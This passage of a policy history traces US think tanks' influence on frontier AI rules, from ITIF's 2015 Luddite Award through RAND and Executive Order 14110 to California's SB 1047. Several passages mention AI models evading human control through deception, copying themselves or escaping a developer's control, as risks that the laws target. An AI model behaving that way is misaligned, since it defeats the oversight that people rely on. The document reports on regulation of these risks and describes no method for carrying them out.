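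Six months later ITIF was less polite. It gives an annual Luddite Award for the year's worst anti-technology idea, and the ten nominees it announced that December included "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, campaigners against autonomous weapons and states that had banned red-light cameras (ITIF, 2015). The alarmists won in January 2016 with 27 percent of a public vote (ITIF, 2016), though an online poll like this is a publicity device and doesn't measure opinion. Musk was also an odd target, because the previous year's award had gone to four states for keeping his car company, Tesla, from selling directly to customers, according to The Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015).

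ITIF made its case most fully that June in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths* (Atkinson 2016). Its argument about catastrophe rests on four premises, and later events are much more relevant to some of them than to others.

Atkinson started from the premise that AI is narrow and human-level machines are unlikely. We would be lucky, he wrote, if machines became smart enough "to make us a sandwich". He pointed out that gains in chip speed were slowing and that progress outside deep learning was modest. ITIF's *EU Policymakers Should Ignore AI Concern Trolls* (2020), published only weeks after OpenAI released GPT-3, still rated the odds of anything near "intelligent" AI in the foreseeable future as extremely low. This premise has failed, because deep learning, the one area Atkinson excepted, was enough to produce single models that write software, prove theorems and draft legislation.

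He also argued that people would stay in control, because "we would never build them unless they are largely safe". No AI has escaped control with catastrophic results, so his prediction has held so far, but his reason looks much weaker. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and then carried on building. They may be wrong about the danger, or may think the benefits justify it, but they plainly didn't wait until they were sure AI was safe.

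ITIF's third premise was that talk of doom would deprive the field of funding. It argued that no legislator would want to be "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race". In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied that investment had risen to record levels as the debate intensified, and that Musk, one of ITIF's supposed Luddites, had just helped to found OpenAI with a pledge of $1 billion. Investment has since grown enormously, so ITIF was wrong about funding. Atkinson's other fear, of a political backlash, has proved more accurate. Members of Congress now propose pauses and bans, though none of these proposals has yet halted development.

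The last premise was that government should deal with risks "if and when they arise" instead of slowing the technology. ITIF added in a 2020 article that mainframe computers had not needed their own laws, and that officials had plenty of time to regulate the internet once its uses became clear. This premise is hard to test against events, because the loss that Bostrom feared would happen only once. In the same article, ITIF also limited its "innovation principle" to technologies whose risks are "modest and not irreversible". The dispute was over whether AI is such a technology, so the principle can't settle it.

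Some of the dispute came from misreading. ITIF wrote in its award report that Bostrom predicted machines that would "seek to enslave or exterminate us", and Russell and Tegmark complained that the report had brought in self-awareness, which plays no part in his argument. They also asked whether Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, who both warned about superhuman machines, were Luddites too. Yet in his 2016 paper, Atkinson asked the government to fund more research on making AI safer and more secure, which is very close to the open letter's request. The two sides disagreed much less about what to fund than about the danger and how to discuss it in public.

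ITIF remains a leading advocate of light regulation, and in 2025 it argued for one national framework in place of differing state AI laws.

### The official record of 2016

The Obama administration took up AI in May 2016. It held five public workshops, including one on safety and control, and received 161 written comments. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects the comments on long-term risk. MIRI, a small Californian nonprofit, had worried about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone.

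The comments divide in ways a reader in 2026 might not expect. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, then a libertarian think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The US Chamber of Commerce made the same mistake as ITIF, thinking that fears of rogue AI assumed machines could become sentient. Boeing's respondent, however, saw "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" in human-level AI. The main professional society of AI researchers said most of its field doubted Bostrom, but still asked for a funded discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". MIRI advised against broad regulation and favoured research, and cooperation among developers to prevent a race. It has since reversed its position, and in 2025 its leaders published a book calling for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

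The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) set out the administration's conclusions in October. It advised that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund some longer-term research. That holds if the danger is remote, but the two sets of policies quickly diverge if it is near, because only people who expect powerful systems soon have reason to demand tests or incident reports for them.

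The officials' position therefore depended mostly on their timeline. They thought human-level AI very unlikely within 20 years, although in a survey cited in the same report, half of AI researchers gave it at least even odds by 2040. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard was one of the few to object at the time. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) suspected that the officials knew better and didn't want to alarm the public.

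The outcome was close to what Niskanen had asked for, but that is poor evidence of its influence, because the council found a general consensus among the commenters against broad regulation, which even MIRI shared. The safety researchers got less than they wanted, but the report discussed their technical agenda and cited one of MIRI's papers, and MIRI called the result "very promising".

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired Congress's first hearing devoted to AI on 30 November 2016. *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, from Cruz's office, names five invited witnesses. The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) lists four who appeared: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon, Steve Chien of NASA and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. None came from a think tank. Witnesses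 at a House science committee hearing in June 2018 came from Carnegie Mellon, OpenAI, an education charity and Congress's audit office, and again none came from a think tank.

Senators raised Musk's remark that building AI was like "summoning the demon", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016). Brockman answered that general AI could be ten to a hundred years away and that more immediate questions mattered more. In his written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he asked for research funding, government monitoring of AI's progress and early attention to safety. By 2025 Brockman was helping to fund Leading the Future, and his colleague Sam Altman was urging the Senate Commerce Committee to take a hands-off approach, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025).

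### AI as a security problem

Cruz opened the 2016 hearing by warning that the United States could lose its lead in AI to China and Russia, with consequences for national security. The best-known think-tank work on the subject came later, so the institutes can't have invented the idea of a race with China. They added detail to it and supplied a version of safety that defence officials could use.

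CNAS was the most active of the institutes in 2018. The year before, China had announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. CNAS set up a task force on AI and national security under Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, and Andrew Moore, who had recently appeared before Cruz. Its researchers compared AI to electricity, a general technology that would strengthen whichever armed forces adopted it best. They also paid close attention to reliability. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at CNAS, argued in *Army of None* (2018) that autonomous weapons could fail in ways their operators would not foresee or have time to stop. A year later he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the real danger of an AI arms race was that countries would cut corners on safety to avoid falling behind. MIRI had warned the White House about such races in 2016, but Scharre's argument did not depend on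 superintelligence.

CNAS also joined Oxford and Cambridge researchers and OpenAI in a February 2018 report on how criminals and hostile states might misuse AI. Its lead author was Miles Brundage, who had reviewed Bostrom's book three years earlier.

CSET opened at Georgetown University in January 2019 with a large grant from Open Philanthropy. It was set up to give officials evidence about the security effects of new technology, beginning with AI. Much of its early work involved counting things such as Chinese researchers, investments and the machines that make advanced chips. Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania also wrote for CSET in its first year about how rival powers might cooperate on AI safety.

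The security framing made it easier for a general or a Republican senator to care about unreliable AI. Analysts who used it also assumed that the United States would build powerful systems, and asked how to build them first and make them work. Scharre saw that those two aims can conflict. Not every security analyst took the larger danger seriously. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a later commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls the existential threat "nonsense with no basis in fact".

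Advocates of this framing had better access to government. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and its 15 members included Work, CSET's founding director Jason Matheny, and three of the four witnesses from Cruz's hearing. It had no members from the Future of Life Institute or from among the critics of the technology industry. CNAS and CSET have since moved closer to the subject Bostrom raised. CNAS published a study of catastrophic AI risks in 2024, and in January 2025 CSET set out what a mandatory incident-reporting scheme should contain.

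### Positions before there was a bill

Brookings, Heritage and Cato later fought over AI laws, but in this period they wrote mostly about subjects other than AI risk. *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming the World*, a long 2018 survey by Darrell West and John Allen at Brookings, recommended more research money, better access to data, a federal advisory committee and attention to bias. Heritage's technology work, under Klon Kitchen, was mainly about China and companies such as Huawei. Cato's Matthew Feeney wrote about drones and police use of facial recognition, out of a libertarian concern with surveillance.

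The AI Now Institute grew out of the New York workshop the White House had co-hosted in July 2016. Its founders, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, wanted to draw attention to harms already happening, and in its annual reports the institute asked public agencies to stop using opaque systems for decisions about benefits or criminal justice. Atkinson had dismissed this worry too, including the idea that AI would enable bias in his list of myths. He expected machines to be less biased than people in most cases. ITIF was therefore arguing with both Bostrom's readers and AI Now, two groups that had little to do with each other.

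Party explains very little of this dispute. A Democratic White House and a Republican Senate chairman both wanted more research and American leadership, and neither proposed rules for advanced AI. ITIF's president, who had come from the Democratic-leaning Progressive Policy Institute, agreed with the libertarian Hagemann about doomsday talk. Cato and AI Now both wanted limits on facial recognition, while ITIF gave a Luddite award nomination to states that restricted licence-plate readers. An institute's expectations of the technology and the harms it already studied were better guides to its position than its politics. But nobody had to choose between party and principle, because Congress had no bill on catastrophic risk to vote on.

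Some institutes have changed their positions more than others since then. Cato's scholars still favour light regulation. Scholars at Brookings now write about catastrophic risk as well as bias and jobs. In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, AI Now treats talk of human-level AI largely as a story that helps the biggest companies, and calls for limits on those companies' power. Heritage has moved furthest, from warning about Chinese technology to campaigning for tougher rules on American AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, which asked only for research in 2015, called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. In March 2026 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from AI companion apps.

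## RAND and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI

In 2016 White House advisers concluded that fears of superintelligence should hardly affect policy. On 30 October 2023, however, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the government about models that could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control. RAND helped the White House prepare the order. Six weeks earlier Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, had given a Senate subcommittee six recommendations, so outsiders can compare his proposals with the order. This is the best-documented case of think-tank influence on frontier AI policy, and critics of the safety movement have cited it ever since.

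### Grants to CSET, RAND and Horizon

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had been building expertise in Washington for almost five years by then. In January 2019 it recommended $55 million over five years to start CSET, according to its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It made another large grant in 2021, which CSET put at $42 million and Open Philanthropy puts at $38.9 million over three years. CSET said this grant brought total funding to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. CSET had a few other donors, but nearly all its money came from Open Philanthropy.

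RAND is much older and richer, with annual revenue of more than $350 million, according to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*) and $10.5 million in October, the month of the order (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*). Brendan Bordelon's Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), also reports $10 million in May for work on biosecurity. If all three gifts were separate, they came to $26 million, or about 7 percent of a year's revenue. They mattered more than that share suggests, because RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend them at his discretion, unlike money from government contracts. Open Philanthropy later gave $2.5 million and $6 million on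 the same terms.

The third recipient, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, pays the salaries of technology specialists who work temporarily in government offices and think tanks. Bordelon writes that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" it in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. By October 2023, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators working most closely on AI with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted to license AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Another fellow had worked for the Senate Commerce Committee, where Ted Cruz was the senior Republican. These placements in Congress are weak evidence about how Order 14110 was written, because presidents issue executive orders without Congress.

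### From think tank to White House

Matheny connects nearly all these institutions. He ran a research agency for the intelligence services, founded CSET, oversaw technology and national security in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and then took over RAND. He also sat on Horizon's board, and in September 2023 he joined the five-member trust that oversees Anthropic. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quotes him telling effective altruists in a 2017 speech that even "fairly junior positions" in government could "wield incredible influence", and that think tanks and contractors offered another way in. Alstott, whose career was similar, managed research programmes at the same agency and held two White House posts before he joined RAND.

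At the White House, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity and later became the president's special adviser on AI. Buchanan kept his job at Georgetown under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and other bodies. The lender usually keeps paying the salary, and the agency may reimburse it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Georgetown paid Buchanan and the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers, not CSET's donor, bore the cost. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

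The Examiner presents Buchanan's best-known work, the limits on exports of advanced chips to China, as a policy that Anthropic supported. The letter it cites, in which Anthropic urged the government to keep the limits, dates from 2025, long after Buchanan began working on them. The letter shows that Anthropic supported the policy but doesn't establish whether anyone adopted it to benefit the company.

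One weakness of the lending system is that agencies don't have to report these loans to the government's personnel office, as Cruz pointed out in a July 2024 letter to the Commerce Secretary (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz noted that agencies had met all the order's 180-day deadlines after hiring only 150 people for AI work, and he suspected that borrowed staff had filled the gap. He put similar questions to three other agencies, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. But his letter also listed other ways to meet the deadlines, such as pausing projects or giving existing employees more work, and he had no figures to show which the agencies had used. He also said borrowed staff cost the agencies nothing, which was not true of Buchanan.

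### What section 4 required of developers

The Federal Register (2023) published the order under the title *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The order covers civil rights, workers, consumers and the government's own use of AI, as well as catastrophic risk. The provisions on catastrophic risk are in Section 4 and centre on the "dual-use foundation model", a general-purpose model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers it learns in training) and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale, and evading human control through deception. The third resembles the danger that Bostrom described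 in 2014.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents certain powers over industry for the sake of national defence. Companies developing such models, or showing an intent to, had to report:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the finished parameters, known as weights, and how they guarded them
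- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response

Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on testing, companies also had to include any test results they had on biological weapons, software flaws and a model's ability to copy itself. The reporting clause did not require anyone to run a test, nor did it give officials the power to stop a release.

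Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. At its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days, though real training is less efficient and takes longer. The 10^26 threshold was several times higher than any AI system had needed so far, according to Alstott, so at first it affected only companies' plans for their next models.

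Two other parts of section 4 matter for the comparison with RAND. One would require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The other directed the White House science office to write a framework encouraging companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen sequences and buyers. Federal agencies would then require the researchers they funded to buy from companies that followed the framework.

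### Alstott's six recommendations

In September 2024 Cruz wrote to Matheny that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in a RAND official's testimony (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The official's testimony, in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), matches the order less closely than Cruz suggested.

| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order | Match |
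|---|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them, and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Owners report clusters; cloud companies report foreign customers only; no security standard for clusters | Partial |
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations protect them against theft and leaks | Developers above 10^26 operations report what protection they have | Partial |
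| Independent assessors review models before training, during it and before release, and unsafe models wait | Developers report the results of tests; no independent review | None |
| A "safe harbor" lets companies and agencies share safety problems | No safe harbour | None |
| Sellers of gene-synthesis services and machines check who their customers are | A framework encourages customer screening; federally funded buyers must use sellers that follow it | Partial |
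| Sellers screen genetic material above a set length, for example 50 base pairs | The same framework covers screening of sequences, with no set length | Partial |

Section 4 of the order contains weaker versions of four recommendations from the testimony and leaves out two. Cruz, who thought the order excessive, was right that it covers much of the same ground as the testimony, but he credited RAND with a much larger victory than it won. The order omits the third recommendation, which was the most demanding. Alstott compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, and it would have created something close to a licensing system. The White House may have left it out because an executive order can use only the powers that existing laws provide.

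Where Alstott wanted companies to act, the weaker order mostly required them to report what they were already doing. It also set a higher threshold for computing clusters than Alstott, who suggested covering those with more than 10,000 advanced chips. A cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the order's threshold only if each chip performed 10^16 operations per second, which was beyond the leading chips of 2023.

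### How much RAND changed

It is unclear from the dates whether the testimony inspired the order. When Alstott spoke on 19 September, the White House had probably drafted much of the order, and he may have been recommending things he already knew were in the draft. But his ideas predated the hearing. Bordelon reports that in April 2023 Alstott emailed members of a network of policy groups a detailed proposal for licensing AI, and told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional aides from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the document wasn't final.

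The evidence of RAND's access is unusually good, because RAND admits it. A spokesperson told Fox News that its researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis" for the order at policymakers' request, but that Matheny, RAND's president, had "no role". Cruz, citing a later Politico report in his letter, wrote that RAND staff had contributed more, supplying "substantial" written drafts and working on section 4 in particular. Both accounts can be true, since the staff could have drafted text without Matheny. Identifying the clauses RAND wrote would require the drafts themselves.

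The best textual evidence that Alstott influenced the order is the figure of 10^26, which appears in both the order and his testimony. A shared number is normally a strong sign of influence, but this one is round, and anyone who wanted to exempt every existing model and catch the next generation might have chosen it. The testimony doesn't include the order's lower threshold for biological data or its measure for clusters. Alstott and the White House's drafters were clearly thinking along the same lines, and he may well have supplied the number, but the text alone can't prove that he did.

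The administration would almost certainly have acted without RAND. In July 2023 the White House had already persuaded leading AI companies to make voluntary promises to test their models and protect the weights, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to license developers. There was also demand for action in the Senate. *Advanced Technology* (2023), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's record of the hearing where Alstott testified, includes an opening statement by Mitt Romney, a Republican who said he was more terrified of AI than hopeful about it. Before any witness spoke, Romney listed testing before release and tracking powerful chips among the ideas he had already heard. All three witnesses came from think tanks (RAND, CSET and CSIS), whereas none of the witnesses at Cruz's 2016 hearing did.

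RAND therefore probably contributed to the details, such as the reporting threshold and the rules for computing clusters and synthetic DNA. Its influence was still considerable, because these details determined which companies had to report and what officials would learn.

### Conflicts of interest

Bordelon's article in October 2023 made the funding of AI policy a public controversy. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has an interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who funded the fellows.

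Open Philanthropy's links to AI companies were close. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the first CSET grant and recommended the October 2023 gift to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board. Matheny, who decided how to spend RAND's gifts, joined Anthropic's trust in the same month that Alstott testified.

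All of them denied that this had affected their work. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it was "misguided" to think that money motivated the funders or their grantees. He said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety research and was not an investment. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved his stake to his charity, when it was reportedly worth about $500 million. RAND said its rules prevented any funder from influencing its conclusions, and that it had reviewed Matheny's seat on the trust. CSET said it had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices.

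These replies answer the charge of profiteering better than the charge that the funder chose people who agreed with it. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity. Matheny's record was public long before the RAND gifts, and Open Philanthropy cited it as a reason for them. No public evidence shows that a funder dictated a clause of the order, but Skaggs's request for disclosure is reasonable, and meeting it would be little burden to the fellowships.

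### Incumbents, censorship and present harms

Cruz also said the order would "protect powerful and established AI companies". Some critics on the left had a similar worry. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said licensing would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Levine replied that rules for frontier models burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and leave alone start-ups that build less dangerous systems. Raji has the better argument about licensing, because a newcomer hoping to catch up would need permission to train a large model. But the order did not require licences, and its reporting duties fell only on companies at or near the frontier. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had also publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", which counts against the theory that Anthropic wanted protection.

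The charge of censorship has less support. Cruz argued that the administration had pressed social media companies to remove posts it disliked and now meant to control AI output with RAND's help. His evidence about RAND was two Homeland Security contracts for research on false information and some RAND papers, one of which suggested rules for content moderation by AI companies. None of this concerns the order's reporting duties. Alstott testified about weapons and dangerous capabilities and never mentioned misinformation, although Gregory Allen of CSIS brought up forged media at the same hearing. Section 4 has no rule about which opinions a model's output may contain. Cruz could have pointed to the order's definition of red-teaming, which includes "discriminatory outputs" among the flaws to look for and which a later administration might have interpreted too broadly. He also wrongly called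 Open Philanthropy, which is funded by Moskovitz and Tuna, "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Researchers who study AI's present harms complained that distant dangers would use up Congress's limited attention. Raji called the focus on existential risk "almost like a caricature" of what people were experiencing, and feared that senators would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, thought that Washington might get only "one shot" at regulating AI. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. CSET pointed out that some of its researchers emphasised harms AI already causes.

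The order partly supports Hiday. Its eight guiding principles include civil rights, workers' interests, consumer protection and privacy, and it cites Venkatasubramanian's blueprint as a foundation. But the compulsory reports in section 4 mainly covered weapons, hacking and loss of control, so Raji's concern about priorities had some basis. Congress passed no general AI law on either kind of harm that year, which suggests that the two groups were not competing for a single available law.

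Both sides agreed that the problem arose partly because Congress and the agencies had too few technical experts of their own and so depended on whoever offered to supply them. Zwetsloot said he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary.

### Revocation and what survived

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three days later he told officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president might revoke the order, and had advised Congress to consider something more permanent. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration said the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime"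 (copy held by CNAS, 2025).

The US AI Safety Institute outlasted the executive order. Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, credits the order with creating the institute, though section 4 of the order doesn't name the institute and assigns the testing work to NIST, its parent agency. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", and had it continue testing models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

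That spring Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system, changed the administration's mind about testing. Kevin Hassett, director of Trump's National Economic Council, suggested requiring developers to prove future models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, is much milder. It invites companies to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The paper predicts little practical change because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements with CAISI.

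Trump's new order has no equivalent of Biden's compulsory reports. Its provision for government review before release resembles Alstott's third recommendation, which Biden's order had left out, but the review is voluntary and concentrates on cyberattacks. The America First Policy Institute, which had complained earlier in the year that CAISI had too little money, welcomed the order (Mahmood, 2026, in *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*). Third Way (2026) objected to the use of an executive order, because presidents had now created and scrapped rules for frontier models several times "by the stroke of a pen".

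### A partisan target

In 2023 powerful people in both parties were concerned about AI's dangers. Romney shared the fears of Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who chaired his subcommittee, and the Republican Josh Hawley worked with Blumenthal on licensing. The order made it easy to associate the subject with Biden. By January 2024 conservatives were preparing to attack the order, and that July, two months before Cruz wrote to RAND, the Republican platform promised to repeal it. The RAND connection gave the order's opponents particular people and grants to attack, but it didn't start the partisan fight. Cruz's letter, which arrived less than eight weeks before the election, linked those people and grants to Kamala Harris's campaign.

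The attacks continued after the order was revoked. In September 2025 Fox News carried an unnamed former defence official's claim that Matheny set out to "infiltrate" government and think tanks with a "doomsayer philosophy". Two months later David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist donors, as Roytburg (2025) reported. Ties to Anthropic became a particular liability. The AI Safety Institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had joined the company, and Goldman suggests that such hires worsened its relations with Trump's team. In April 2026 the administration dismissed Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, after only days as head of CAISI. Officials said they had not been told of his appointment.

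RAND now describes its work differently. Its spokesperson told Fox News that existential threat was "not the lens" through which it looked at AI, and that much of its research served Trump's Action Plan, including studies of model evaluations and biosecurity. In 2023, Alstott had asked the Senate for action on both subjects.

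## State frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

When President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, AI companies no longer had to tell the federal government about their largest models. State legislators were already writing similar duties into bills. California's SB 1047 was the first to reach a governor, who vetoed it in September 2024. California passed a milder law, SB 53, a year later, and New York and Illinois followed with the RAISE Act and SB 315. All three laws require the largest developers to report serious safety failures to the state and to publish a safety framework explaining how they test for severe risks and what they do when they find them. SB 1047 would also have let the state sue developers whose carelessness led to a disaster.

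### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 with future models in mind. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and to costly modifications of them. Biden's order had used the same 10^26 figure. The bill's definition of a large computing cluster also followed the order, including the requirement that the machines be connected at more than 100 gigabits per second.

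Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety protocol. The developer also had to publish the protocol, with trade secrets and other sensitive details removed. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". This term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a crime by a model acting with little human supervision, as well as other harms of comparable severity. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

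The bill required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents, including the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours, even if no one had been hurt. Employees and contractors could report concerns to the attorney general, even about models too small for the rest of the bill to cover. Companies that rented out computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model. This requirement was closer to the Senate testimony of RAND's Jeff Alstott than to Biden's order, which covered only foreign customers.

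The attorney general could sue a developer whose violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, that meant up to about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The state could also seek damages. Courts would judge whether the developer had taken "reasonable care", partly by comparing its safety protocol with those of companies that had similar models. An earlier version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), required "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk, and would have created a state Frontier Model Division to oversee developers. By August legislators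 had softened the standard and dropped the proposed division, leaving a nine-member board.

### Sponsors and opponents

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it and often help to write it. None of SB 1047's three sponsors was a think tank. One, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and had received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy. Another, Encode Justice, began as a youth movement for AI regulation. The third, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on living standards and corporate power. The bill also included CalCompute, a public computing cluster for university researchers and start-ups, which gave people with no interest in catastrophic risk a reason to support it.

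The opponents that the committee named in June 2024 were all business groups: the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. OpenAI also opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Some of the objections were about drafting, and legislators dealt with them. The California Chamber pointed out that one exemption required developers to vouch for a model before training it, although they could test it only afterwards. The committee agreed that this was confusing and deleted the exemption. The Chamber was unhappy with the change because every developer of a covered model would now have to do the tests. It also feared that companies would have to be able to switch off copies that other people had downloaded, which would make it impossible to release models openly. The committee limited the duty to copies that the developer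 controlled.

The Chamber's third objection was that liability should fall on the person who meant to do harm, not on the company that built the tool, and better drafting could not settle it. Free-market think tanks made similar arguments. Adam Thierer of R Street and Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, wanted government to punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate the models, and they opposed one state setting rules for a national industry. ITIF's Center for Data Innovation thought the bill undercut more sensible federal work. These institutes argued in articles and interviews, so a list of registered opponents understates their part in the debate.

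Their argument works well for ordinary crime, where the police can find the culprit and a court can make him pay, but less well for the disasters in SB 1047. A terrorist who releases a pathogen can't compensate the victims, and if a model has escaped its developer's control, perhaps nobody intended the harm. Ball's worry about open models was harder to answer. Even after the amendments, a developer who released a model's weights had to take reasonable care over what others might do with modified copies, and nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable.

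### The veto

The Assembly and Senate passed the bill by large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, and applied strict standards to basic functions as long as a large model performed them. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and rejected the view that a state has no role in regulating the national-security risks of AI.

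Newsom's worry about small models was a reason to cover more developers, while his worry about basic functions was a reason to cover fewer. The law he signed in 2025 suggests that neither was decisive. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, took no account of the setting in which a model is used, and added a revenue test that exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. It differed from the vetoed bill mainly in requiring much less of the companies it covered. That lighter burden and intense lobbying by the technology industry explain Newsom's change of position better than his veto message does.

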